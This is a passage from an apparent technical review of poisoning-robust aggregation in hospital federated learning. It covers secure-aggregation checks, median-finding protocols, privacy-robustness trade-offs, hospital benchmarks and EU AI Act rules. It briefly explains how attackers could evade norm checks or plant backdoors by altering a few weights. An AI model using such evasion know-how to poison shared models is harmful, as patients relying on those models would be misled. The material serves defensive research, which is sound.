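| Total length, compressed update | 208 | 5 | 82 |
| Size of every weight | 2,216 | 24 | 85 |
| Size of a random sample of weights | 131 | 24 | 85 |

Sampling catches most cheating because the server chooses which weights to check after the clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of an update's weights exceed the limit, a check of about 3,700 random weights has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. An attacker could still escape detection by enlarging only a handful of weights. Lycklama and colleagues think this would take an extremely sophisticated attack, but the 2022 backdoor that altered only the weights for a few rare words comes close.

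In their tests, a length limit stopped a single malicious client from planting a backdoor on common images, even when the client took part in every round. The limit was much less effective against backdoors on rare inputs, as *Attack of the Tails* would suggest.

In *EIFFeL*, Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) object that RoFL can detect a bad update but cannot remove it from the sum, so one client could stall training by failing the check in every round. In a federation of ten hospitals, this is a nuisance at most, because the server knows which hospital failed and can exclude it.

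EIFFeL uses secret sharing to remove bad updates. To share the number 9 so that any two clients can recover it, the owner picks a random line that starts at 9, such as 9 + 4x, and gives three other clients its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 17 and 21. Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the 9, but a single point is consistent with every possible starting value. A curve of higher degree requires more clients to cooperate. Each client shares its update in this way, along with a proof that the update is valid. The other clients check the proof on their shares, and the server adds up only the updates that pass. The server can correct for clients that lie about their shares if fewer than about a third of all clients are malicious (the exact condition allows two out of ten).

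The server can choose any test that compares a single update with public information. For example, it could require the update to point in roughly the same direction as a gradient computed from the server's own data, much as FLTrust does. It cannot use the median or Krum, because those methods compare hidden updates with one another.

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds and each client sent 13 MB when the update had 1,000 numbers. With 10,000 numbers, a round took 20.5 seconds and each client sent 132 MB. Neural networks used in practice are larger, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed each update to this size, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 7 points. Small federations may not need the compression, because the data each client sends grows with the number of clients times the number of malicious ones. With ten hospitals, two of them malicious,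 each would send about 70 MB for the full update of 273,000 weights.

### Running a robust rule on hidden updates

Clients can also compute the robust rule itself on shares. Addition takes very little work, because each client adds the shares it holds. Multiplication generally takes a round of messages, and comparing two numbers takes many multiplications, so sorting values for a median is slow.

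BREA, an earlier system, computes the distance between every pair of updates from secret shares of them. The server sees all the distances and uses them to run Multi-Krum, but they could also reveal which hospital's patients are unusual. BREA's computation grows with the cube of the number of clients, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found EIFFeL 2.5 times faster with 50 clients and 18.5 times faster with 250. Sable, another system, computes a trimmed mean on encrypted updates. According to *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), it relies on one powerful server to follow the protocol.

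Filtering updates without revealing them is easier if two servers each hold one share of every update, since neither learns anything unless they collude. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this unrealistic for a company such as Meta, because the second server would need an independent owner willing to do half the work. Lycklama and colleagues heard from industry that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit. Hospitals may find it easier, since a consortium already contains independent institutions that want the same model.

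A compromise with less overhead is to reveal sums over small groups. SHARE, which Touat and colleagues describe, puts clients into random groups, runs secure aggregation within each and applies a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group's average. Ten hospitals with f = 2 need at least five groups for a median, so each hospital shares a group with only one other. If that partner colludes with the server, the two can recover the hospital's update by subtraction. Reshuffling the groups every round can leak more, because if updates change little between rounds, the server can work out A, B and C from the sums A + B, B + C and A + C.

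Trusted hardware would avoid most of this computation. The server runs the rule inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor whose memory the server's operator cannot read, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. Any rule then runs at close to normal speed. However, the clients must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing.

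### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Giskard computes a coordinate-wise median without a server and without comparing hidden values. For each weight, the parties start with a range of permitted values and repeat these steps:

1. Each party compares its own value with the midpoint of the range and notes 1 if the value is no larger, or 0 if it is.
2. It secret-shares this bit with a small committee of other parties, which adds up the shares it receives.
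3. The committees pass their totals up a tree to a root committee, which adds random noise and reveals the overall count.
4. If more than half the parties noted 1, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

With five updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, a starting range of −2 to 2, and no noise, the midpoints are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. The numbers of updates at or below them are 0, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 2. After these six steps the range is 1.0625 to 1.125, which contains the median, 1.1. A Byzantine party can change each count by at most one. The committee enforces this limit by computing b(1 − b) on the shares of each bit b, which gives zero only if b is 0 or 1.

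The protocol has no trusted server, but it assumes that fewer than a quarter of the parties are Byzantine and that the attacker chooses them before the protocol draws the committees at random. It also assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that every party has a verified public key.

Touat and colleagues calculated Giskard's data traffic from formulas based on their code, without running the protocol at full scale. It scales well with the number of parties. With 10% of parties Byzantine, the busiest party would send and receive 392 GB if there were 1,000 parties and 1.99 TB if there were a million. A design with a single committee would need up to 722 times as much. But these figures cover the median of only one weight, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a small network of 60,000 weights, the busiest of 1,000 parties would have to send and receive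 about 24 million GB per round, which is too much for any federation to train a neural network this way.

In separate accuracy tests without encryption, where 25 of 100 clients were Byzantine, the median search reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under the *Fall of Empires* attack when clients had nearly equal mixes of classes, but 18% when the mixes were very uneven. CAF, a stronger filter, reached 97% with uneven mixes, but its calculations are too complex to be practical on shares.

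### Why privacy noise weakens robust rules

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but not the finished model, which can also reveal training data. Differential privacy limits this leak. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any outcome. With parameters ε and δ, an outcome that had probability p before the change can have probability at most e^ε · p + δ after it. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. Some systems protect a client's whole dataset this way instead of a single record.

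To achieve this, each client clips its gradient to a maximum length, and either the client or the server adds random noise to every weight. If the clients trust the server, it can add the noise once, after combining the updates. Otherwise, each client must add its own noise before sending its update, which makes the honest updates differ much more from one another.

The noise can be far larger than the gradient. A hospital with 10,000 records might train a million weights for 1,000 rounds in batches of 100, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. If it clips gradients to length 1, a standard formula, without its constant factor, gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 per weight. Over a million weights, the noise has a length of about 20. For ten clients and f = 2, Krum's proof requires it to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the noise to a length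 of about 5, still far above that limit. An attacker who shifts every weight by one standard deviation of this reduced noise can therefore hide a change several times as long as the gradient.

### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that some of this loss is unavoidable if the server may be curious about the data. Suppose each of n clients holds m records and the model has d weights. Leaving out logarithms, any algorithm that is both private and robust can end with a loss above the best possible by an amount of order

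d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²

The first term is the error due to privacy alone, and the middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness. The last term is the error due to robustness alone, which depends on how much the clients' data differs. Halving ε multiplies the first two terms by four, while having ten times as many records per client divides them by a hundred.

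The middle term is f/d times the first, so it is negligible for two attackers and a million weights. It is this small only with a good enough aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the best known guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes it f times the first term. Allouah and colleagues reached the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, with a rule that examines every group of n − f updates and averages the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Like the search for the tightest cluster, this is practical for ten hospitals but not for a hundred clients with f = 10.

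The full theorem applies only to very strict privacy. For ten clients with 10,000 records each, it requires ε below about 0.018. The part of the theorem that gives the middle term allows any ε below 1. The matching upper bound assumes a strongly convex loss and gradients that never exceed a fixed length.

The conflict between privacy and robustness largely disappears when the server is trusted, and Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that the two then reinforce each other. A robust aggregation rule already limits how far a few inputs can move the result, so less noise is needed to hide any one of them.

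### Weaker assumptions in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduced CafCor, in which clients can get close to the accuracy of a trusted server by making most of their noise cancel. Each pair of clients shares a secret seed, which both use to generate the same random numbers. One client adds these numbers to its update and the other subtracts them, as with masks, and each client also adds a little independent noise. Unlike in secure aggregation, the server may look at each noisy update, so it can run a robust rule, the filter CAF, which gives outlying updates less weight.

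The noise does not fully cancel when there are attackers. If CAF gives a client less weight, part of the noise that client shared with the others stays in the result. A malicious client can also reveal its seeds to the server, which exposes some of the noise protecting its partners. Allouah and colleagues' proof of accuracy near that of a trusted server therefore holds only when few clients are corrupt.

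Giskard's root committee serves the same purpose, since it adds noise only after the parties have combined their answers. Touat and colleagues simulated 11,850 parties, 24% of them Byzantine, and report about 91% accuracy on handwritten characters against reversed updates at ε = 10. That is about 56 percentage points higher than when each client adds noise. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, Giskard reached 63% at ε = 100, compared with 16% for CAF with client noise, but ε = 100 gives little formal privacy because it allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of e^100.

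This approach needs many parties, because otherwise the noise is much larger than the counts it protects. Giskard has to protect every count for every weight, and by its formula, one round with 60,000 weights and ten counts per weight requires noise with a standard deviation of about 440 at ε = 10. With ten hospitals, each true count is at most 10.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that gradients are bounded, which fails even for a simple quadratic loss. Each client clips the difference between its current momentum and a running record of what it has already sent. This difference shrinks as the record approaches the momentum. The proof covers neural networks and requires a limit on the differences between clients only at the start of training.

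In Islamov and colleagues' bound, the effects of privacy and of Byzantine clients multiply, so attackers amplify the effect of the privacy noise. Unlike the best results without privacy, the bound also leaves an error when all clients hold identical data. They tested the method only on MNIST, with 20 honest clients holding equal shares of the data, and it matched or beat two alternatives.

### A framework for banks and hospitals

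*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) proposes a method for regulated industries in which each client clips its update and adds noise, and the server takes a trimmed mean. The paper appeared online in September 2026 despite its earlier journal date. Nayak tested the method on 12,000 synthetic records with 24 features, split among 20 simulated institutions, five of which reversed and doubled their updates. About 30% of the records belonged to the class that stands for fraud or illness. The F1 score combines the share of those cases that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

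| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 84.1 | 0.722 |
| FedAvg | 67.7 | 0.030 |
| FedAvg with noise | 66.3 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise (proposed) | 65.1 | 0.119 |

Nayak emphasises that the proposed method's F1 score is about four times that of FedAvg under attack. But the method's accuracy is 65.1%, lower than the roughly 70% that a model would achieve by labelling every record as normal. Comparing the method with the trimmed mean alone is more useful, and shows that the noise reduced the F1 score by more than two-thirds.

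The noise also provides very little privacy. Nayak's formula gives ε of about 9 for these settings, but it assumes that each client takes part in only one round in 20. In the algorithm, every client reports in every round, which raises the formula's result to about 186. The formula also omits a term that is large when the noise is this small. With Touat and colleagues' conversion, ε is more than 900.

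Nayak did not test small-shift attacks or backdoors, which are harder to filter than doubled, reversed updates. Nayak also used no real bank or hospital records. The framework has no secure aggregation, so the server reads all the updates, and only this noise protects them.

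## 2020 to 2026: tests on hospital data

Most experiments on robust aggregation divide images of digits or small photographs among dozens of artificial clients of equal size. Hospital federations are usually smaller, and their members hold very different amounts of data. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) contains seven healthcare datasets, each with its original division among two to six institutions. The table describes three of them.

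| Dataset | Task | Clients | Training cases per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predict whether a patient has it | 4 hospitals | 199, 172, 85, 30 |
| Breast cancer | Predict survival | 6 regions | 248, 164, 156, 129, 129, 40 |
| Skin lesions | Sort images into eight types | 6 centres | 9,930, 3,163, 2,691, 1,807, 655, 351 |

Participants with the least data tend to gain the most from federated learning. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, trained models on data from 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Most of the substantial gains over local training were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

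### What two large federations used

Some projects are much larger. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the FeTS federation, which used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites to train and test a model that outlines glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. Of these sites, 49 trained as separate clients, one further client held public data from another 16, and the last six supplied only test data. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes the EXAM study, in which 20 institutions trained a model on 16,148 cases to predict how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms would need. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021) lists the cases per site. The largest site had 2,994 cases,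 the smallest had 24, and the three largest held 53% of the total.

Both federations used FedAvg, weighted by the amount of data at each site, rather than a robust rule. Neither paper reports using its model to treat patients. Pati and colleagues released their model for others to deploy, and Flores and colleagues expected the participating sites to validate the model further before introducing it into care. Other hospital federations may have made different choices. A later competition on the brain-tumour task invited new aggregation methods, but *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* says they were meant to improve segmentation and shorten training.

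FeTS relied on trust between its members. It encrypted the connections and ran the server's program in a secure enclave, but neither measure stops a bad update from a member. Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the threats that remain.

One hospital in the federation, Site 48, was a faulty client because some of the tumour outlines in its 46 cases were wrongly drawn. Pati and colleagues monitored the shared model's validation score, which exposed errors large enough to lower it. They found Site 48's errors only after training, when they looked for hospitals where the model scored unusually badly. The shared model had kept improving despite these errors, probably because Site 48 supplied only about 0.8% of the training data. They do not know how much better the model would have been without them.

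### Which rules a small federation can run

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested FedAvg and seven robust rules on the three datasets in the table above. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, and then each pair did. Most configurations ran 20 times with different random seeds, for 54,214 training runs in all. The attackers swapped labels, reversed their updates, sent random noise, sent a reversed copy of the honest mean at half strength, or used the small-shift attack.

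The number of clients alone excludes several rules.

| Rule | 4 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 1 | 6 hospitals, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median, centred clipping | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Trimmed mean | Same as median | Valid | Same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Bulyan | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. The trimmed mean can be used with four hospitals, but dropping the highest and lowest values leaves two, whose average is the median. No rule can work if two of the four hospitals are attackers, because half the clients are then Byzantine. Bucketing does not help a federation this small, since even six hospitals with one attacker would leave only three buckets.

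### When one hospital holds most of the data

FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data, and an operator may want a robust rule to do the same. In Malkani's runs without an attacker, this weighting raised FedAvg's score by 3.4 points on heart disease, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions.

A weighted median sorts the clients' values and picks the one at which the running total of their weights passes one half. On the skin-lesion data, the largest centre has 53.4% of the weight and the other five have 46.6% between them. The running total therefore cannot pass one half until it includes the largest centre, so the weighted median always copies that centre's update. The weighted geometric median does almost exactly the same. If each update pulls the result towards itself with a force equal to its weight, the other five centres cannot move the result away from the largest centre's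 update, even when they all pull in the same direction.

This hurts the other centres even when every centre is honest. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 74.3% with weighted FedAvg and 43.1% with the weighted median. The five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part, since they would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation. If the largest centre is the attacker, the server adopts its false update in full, even though only one client in six is Byzantine. With weighted centred clipping, the server doesn't copy the largest centre's update, but that centre still has more influence than the other five combined.

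A federation can get into this position without planning to. Cleveland, the largest hospital in the heart-disease data, holds 40.9% of the cases. If the second-largest client, Hungary, dropped out, Cleveland's share would rise to 63.4%. A hospital could also lie about how much data it has. The smallest skin-lesion centre has 351 images and the other five have 18,246 between them, so the smallest could control a weighted median by claiming 18,247. Malkani assumed that hospitals report the size of their datasets honestly.

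### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the federation loses its honest data and also receives its false updates. To separate the two effects, Malkani repeated each run without that hospital, training the remaining hospitals on the same batches as before. The drop from the honest run to this control is due to the missing data, and any further drop in the attacked run is due to the attack.

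The table gives both in percentage points for the skin-lesion data when the largest centre attacks. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each type of lesion. A plus sign means the model did better under attack than in the control.

| Rule | Missing data, equal weights | Attack, equal weights | Missing data, weighted by data | Attack, weighted by data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
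| FedAvg | −10.6 | −8.5 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | −9.1 | −2.3 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Multi-Krum | −13.5 | +2.0 | −17.5 | −1.7 |

With equal weights, the two medians, centred clipping and the trimmed mean lost 7.5 to 10.4 points to the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 to the attack. Someone who compared only the honest and attacked runs would have attributed all 11.3 points that the median lost to the attack, but a perfect filter could have recovered only about a third of them. With weights, the attack alone lowered the scores of the two medians and centred clipping by 16.1 to 25.1 points. The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum avoided this because they use client counts to determine what to discard, then weight the rest.

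The heart-disease results are similar. When one of the two largest hospitals attacked, the equally weighted rules lost 15.0 to 19.1 points from missing data and at most 2.6 from the attack. In the breast-cancer data, the largest region holds only 28.6% of the cases, so no client controls a weighted median. Weighting clients by the amount of data they hold still increased the attack damage to the geometric median from 6.9 points to 14.5.

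These averages leave out the small-shift attack. Malkani's version calculates the false update from a mean that includes the attacker's own honest update, which partly restores the missing data and would distort the comparison. The low damage figures therefore describe fairly crude attacks. In a separate test on heart disease, the attacker shifted every weight by one standard deviation. This lowered the average score less than any other attack did, but the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under median aggregation, while its accuracy hardly changed with FedAvg.

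The benefit of robust rules also depended on the dataset. Averaged over all attackers and attacks, a single malicious client lowered FedAvg's score by 8.8 points on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions. With robust rules, the drop was 1.5 to 5.5 points. On heart disease, with only four hospitals, equally weighted FedAvg reached 64.3% accuracy under attack, and the equally weighted robust rules reached 64.1% to 65.0%.

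### Which hospitals lose influence when nobody attacks

Malkani also measured how much each client contributed to the aggregate when all were honest but the server was set to tolerate one attacker. An influence of 1 means a client contributed its full equal share, and 0 means it contributed nothing. The table gives each rule's average score with equal weights, followed by the client with the least influence. The breast-cancer score is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by survival.

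| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 (Switzerland, 0.49) | 79.2 (South, 0.64) | 44.3 (largest, 0.48) |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 (Switzerland, 0.49) | 80.5 (South, 0.80) | 46.5 (largest, 0.63) |
| Geometric median | 70.1 (Switzerland, 0.66) | 79.7 (West, 0.40) | 44.2 (largest, 0.43) |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 (Switzerland, 0.64) | 81.9 (West, 0.87) | 49.4 (largest, 0.83) |
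| Multi-Krum | Invalid | 81.2 (West, 0.58) | 48.0 (fourth-largest, 0.00) |
| Krum | Invalid | 69.0 (South, 0.00) | 23.2 (largest, 0.00) |

Robust aggregation reduces the influence of the client whose updates lie farthest from the rest, whatever its size. In the heart disease data, that client is Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, while in the skin lesion data it is usually the largest centre. On skin lesions, the geometric median more than halved the largest centre's influence and gave the smallest centre 1.67 times its share. The smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but average accuracy over all lesion types fell by 5.4 points. When Krum followed a single client on the breast cancer data, it selected Canada, the smallest region, 4.4 times as often as it would have if every region were selected equally often, and scored 13 points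 below FedAvg.

Loss of influence matters because a model can fail badly on patients from a hospital that didn't help train it. Under the weighted trimmed mean, a heart-disease model trained without Hungary's data was 34.4 points less accurate on Hungary's patients than one trained with it. On skin lesions, the largest such difference was 42 points.

Malkani recommends equally weighted centred clipping as the best overall compromise. It barely reduced performance on any of the three datasets when there was no attacker. When the largest hospital attacked, performance fell by at most 2.9 points on heart disease and skin lesions, but by 8.7 points on breast cancer.

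### Small test sets and simple models

All of these results come from one author, and the models were simple. The heart-disease and breast-cancer models are linear, and for skin lesions Malkani trained only the last layer of an image network. Training a full network would give an attacker many more weights in which to hide malicious changes, so the damage could be larger.

Some of the test sets are very small. The Swiss one has 16 patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by more than six percentage points. The breast-cancer test set contains 32 deaths, one of them in Canada and two in Europe. Malkani's error margins cover variation between random seeds but not between samples of patients, so the ranking of rules on breast cancer is less certain than the narrow margins make it look. The skin-lesion test set, with 4,650 images, is much more reliable. None of the tests included a backdoor.

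### Faults without an attacker

Malkani mostly studied deliberate attacks. In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) also studied honest clients with faulty equipment or data. They divided images of colorectal tissue equally among ten clients and added blood cells, grease spots and similar artefacts to some clients' training images. Without a defence, three such clients lowered the shared model's accuracy by 50% to 60%. Other clients added noise to their updates or reversed them.

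Their method, ASMR, does not need to know how many clients are faulty. The server

1. measures the angle between every pair of clients' models,
2. gives each client an outlier score, which is high if its model points away from the others while they point in similar directions,
3. sorts the scores and finds the largest gap between neighbouring ones, and
4. excludes every client above the gap and averages the rest.

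In one set of runs, the same three clients were faulty in every round. In another, four clients each had a 75% chance of being faulty in any round, an average of three per round. The table gives accuracy in percent. DnC, a 2021 defence, removes the updates that lie farthest out along the direction in which updates vary most, and CFL sorts clients into clusters. Multi-Krum and DnC always removed three clients.

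| Method | Artefacts, three faulty | Artefacts, varying number | All faults mixed, three faulty | All faults mixed, varying number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnC | 80.0 | 77.2 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| CFL | 92.9 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 46.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1 | 62.1 | 92.8 | 79.8 |
| ASMR | 93.1 | 93.4 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

Multi-Krum did as well as ASMR or slightly better when it was given the correct number of faulty clients, f. When that number varied, all four clients were faulty in about 32% of rounds, so a rule that removes only three kept at least one of them. An operator who sets f to the average number of faults will often set it too low, and equipment faults probably vary in this way.

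The tests favoured ASMR because Konstantin and colleagues distributed the images at random, so every healthy client had the same mix of tissue and none stood out. They say that data that differs between clients should be tested next. Like loss-based clustering, ASMR excludes at least one client in almost every round even if all are healthy, and in a real federation that could be the same unusual hospital each time. ASMR also assumes that faulty clients fail independently. If several hospitals had the same scanner fault, their models might point in similar directions and support one another.

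### Voting on the direction of each weight

In *FedSECA* (2024), Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues tested a rule for federations of institutions on the same skin-lesion data, with two attackers among the six centres. For each weight in the model, the clients vote on whether it should rise or fall. The server

1. gives each client a voting weight, which is higher if its signs mostly agree with those of many other clients,
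2. shortens long updates to the median length and caps each number at the median size for that weight,
3. keeps only the largest 10% of the numbers in each client's update,
4. takes a weighted vote on the sign of every weight, and
5. averages the values that have the winning sign.

For the five updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100, the votes are all positive. With a single weight, the third step removes nothing. The median size is 1.1, so the server averages 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 and gets 1.04, close to the honest mean of 1.075. If the fifth client sends −4.3 instead, the others outvote it and the result is 1.025. The rule counts all clients equally, however much data they have, because a malicious client could misreport the amount.

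Benjamin and colleagues trained a full image network and tried seven attacks. The table gives F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect model, averaged over the last five rounds. The last column averages the scores from the seven attacks and the run without an attack. The Huber-loss rule behaves like the mean for updates close to the centre and like the geometric median for distant ones.

| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Small shifts | Worst attack | Average |
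|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Geometric median | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Huber loss | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| FedSECA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

FedSECA was the only rule that scored at least 0.4 under every attack, but its average score was barely higher than the Huber-loss rule's. With no attack, it scored a third lower than FedAvg. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that it discards small gradients which the model needs to tell similar lesions apart. Averaged over the seven attacks, FedSECA scored 0.52 and FedAvg 0.39, so FedSECA has the higher expected score only if the chance of an attack is above about 67%. FedAvg did better than FedSECA with wrong labels,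 which are probably the most likely fault in a hospital.

On two other image datasets, where the classes were easier to separate or the model was trained from scratch, FedSECA withstood all the attacks with a smaller loss in performance. Without an attacker, it scored 0.81 to FedAvg's 0.88 on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 to FedAvg's 0.98 on satellite images.

The results also qualify Malkani's advice. Centred clipping again did not lower scores when there was no attacker, but it collapsed under several attacks. Its scores equal FedAvg's in the first three columns, which suggests that the clipping radius was too wide to change most updates. Malkani set the radius from the typical distance between honest updates and the previous aggregate, and used gentler attacks. An operator who adopts centred clipping because it is harmless in normal use should check that the radius is small enough to clip some updates.

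### Unusual patients and the rejection of outliers

Benjamin and colleagues object that many robust rules treat large deviations as malicious when they may come from differences in data, which are a main reason for hospitals to collaborate. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the method's drawbacks, and an average over all patients can hide them. In Malkani's heart-disease runs without an attacker, the weighted median scored 73.8% on average, only half a point below weighted FedAvg, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under FedAvg. The weighted median also gave Switzerland no influence on the model.

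Centred clipping limits unusual updates instead of discarding them. It preserved most of each client's influence in two of Malkani's datasets, but Switzerland still had only 0.64 of its share. The operator has to choose between protection and Switzerland's influence, because a smaller clipping radius would protect better against attackers but reduce Switzerland's influence further.

*Don't Reach for the Stars* (Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) replaces the single shared model with LIGHTYEAR, a system in which hospitals send their models directly to one another. Each hospital runs the models it receives on its own validation data, measures how well their predictions agree with those of its own model, and uses the results to choose which ones to combine. A children's hospital could then learn from other children's hospitals even if they were a minority of the participants. On two datasets,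 LIGHTYEAR gave clients better models than server-based methods and earlier methods without a server, including when some clients sent noise, reversed models or random weights.

Testing predictions is more informative than measuring distances between updates, because two models with very different weights can behave alike. But the test's reliability depends on the hospital's own data and model. A hospital with 30 patients has little data to test with, and one whose model misses a rare condition may prefer other models that miss it too. A lone children's hospital might find no suitable partner, and the general hospitals would have no reason to select its model, so their models would still learn nothing from its patients. Each hospital's model would also need its own safety testing.

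In a small federation, people can investigate an outlier before a rule rejects it. Malkani recommends tracking the model's accuracy at every hospital, and Pati and colleagues wish they had received automatic alerts for low scores, which might have exposed Site 48's errors during training. Site 48 scored low because its reference outlines were wrong, but a hospital with correct outlines and unusual patients could score just as low. A radiologist at the hospital can distinguish the two causes by looking at some of the failed cases, and the scans need not leave the building.

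## Rules for medical AI as they stand in 2026

Software that reads scans for diagnosis is a medical device in both the European Union and the United States, and its maker must show it is safe before selling it. No binding rule in either place prescribes how to combine updates from several hospitals, or how many faulty hospitals a model must withstand. But makers must show how they control bad data and tampering, and robust aggregation can be part of that evidence.

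### The AI Act and device law in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for most diagnostic software. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that a political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled a long-standing question from manufacturers by confirming that these duties apply in addition to the medical device regulation.

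That agreement became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The amendment removed machinery from the products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly but left medical devices in. It also postponed the high-risk duties for devices by a year.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together |
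| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit overlapping duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to medical devices |

The acts due on 2 August 2027 could still reduce the regulatory burden. They may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the articles on training data and robustness, wherever device law already gives equal protection.

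The maker goes through a single assessment for device law and the AI Act. A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products, follows the procedure in device law and checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The members of a federation first have to settle who the maker is. The AI Act calls the maker the "provider" and defines it as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider is responsible for the model even though other institutions helped to train it.

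### Faults and poisoning under Article 15

The 2026 amendment did not change the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of all three and maintain that level throughout its life. The maker must also declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

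Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. For accidents, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or look of the images a model receives. In a federation, the model may be less accurate on that hospital's new images, and the hospital's updates may also move away from everyone else's, so a robust rule could discard the updates that would improve its accuracy on them.

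The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. An intruder in a hospital's image archive clearly fits this description. A member hospital that deliberately sends false updates fits less well, because the federation has authorised it to take part.

Article 15's definition of model poisoning also fits federated learning poorly. NIST's taxonomy includes forged updates, but Article 15 refers to manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", which sounds more like a model downloaded from elsewhere. A lawyer could argue that a hospital's locally trained model is such a component. The argument may seldom matter, since an outsider who forges an update is trying to alter the system's outputs, and the general duty covers that.

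Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning. Robust aggregation is mainly a "control" measure, because it limits the damage from a false update that nobody has recognised. Methods that exclude whole clients, such as ASMR, can also help with detection if somebody investigates why the server excluded a hospital. The maker needs other measures to keep intruders out of the archive and to repair a model that has already learned from false data.

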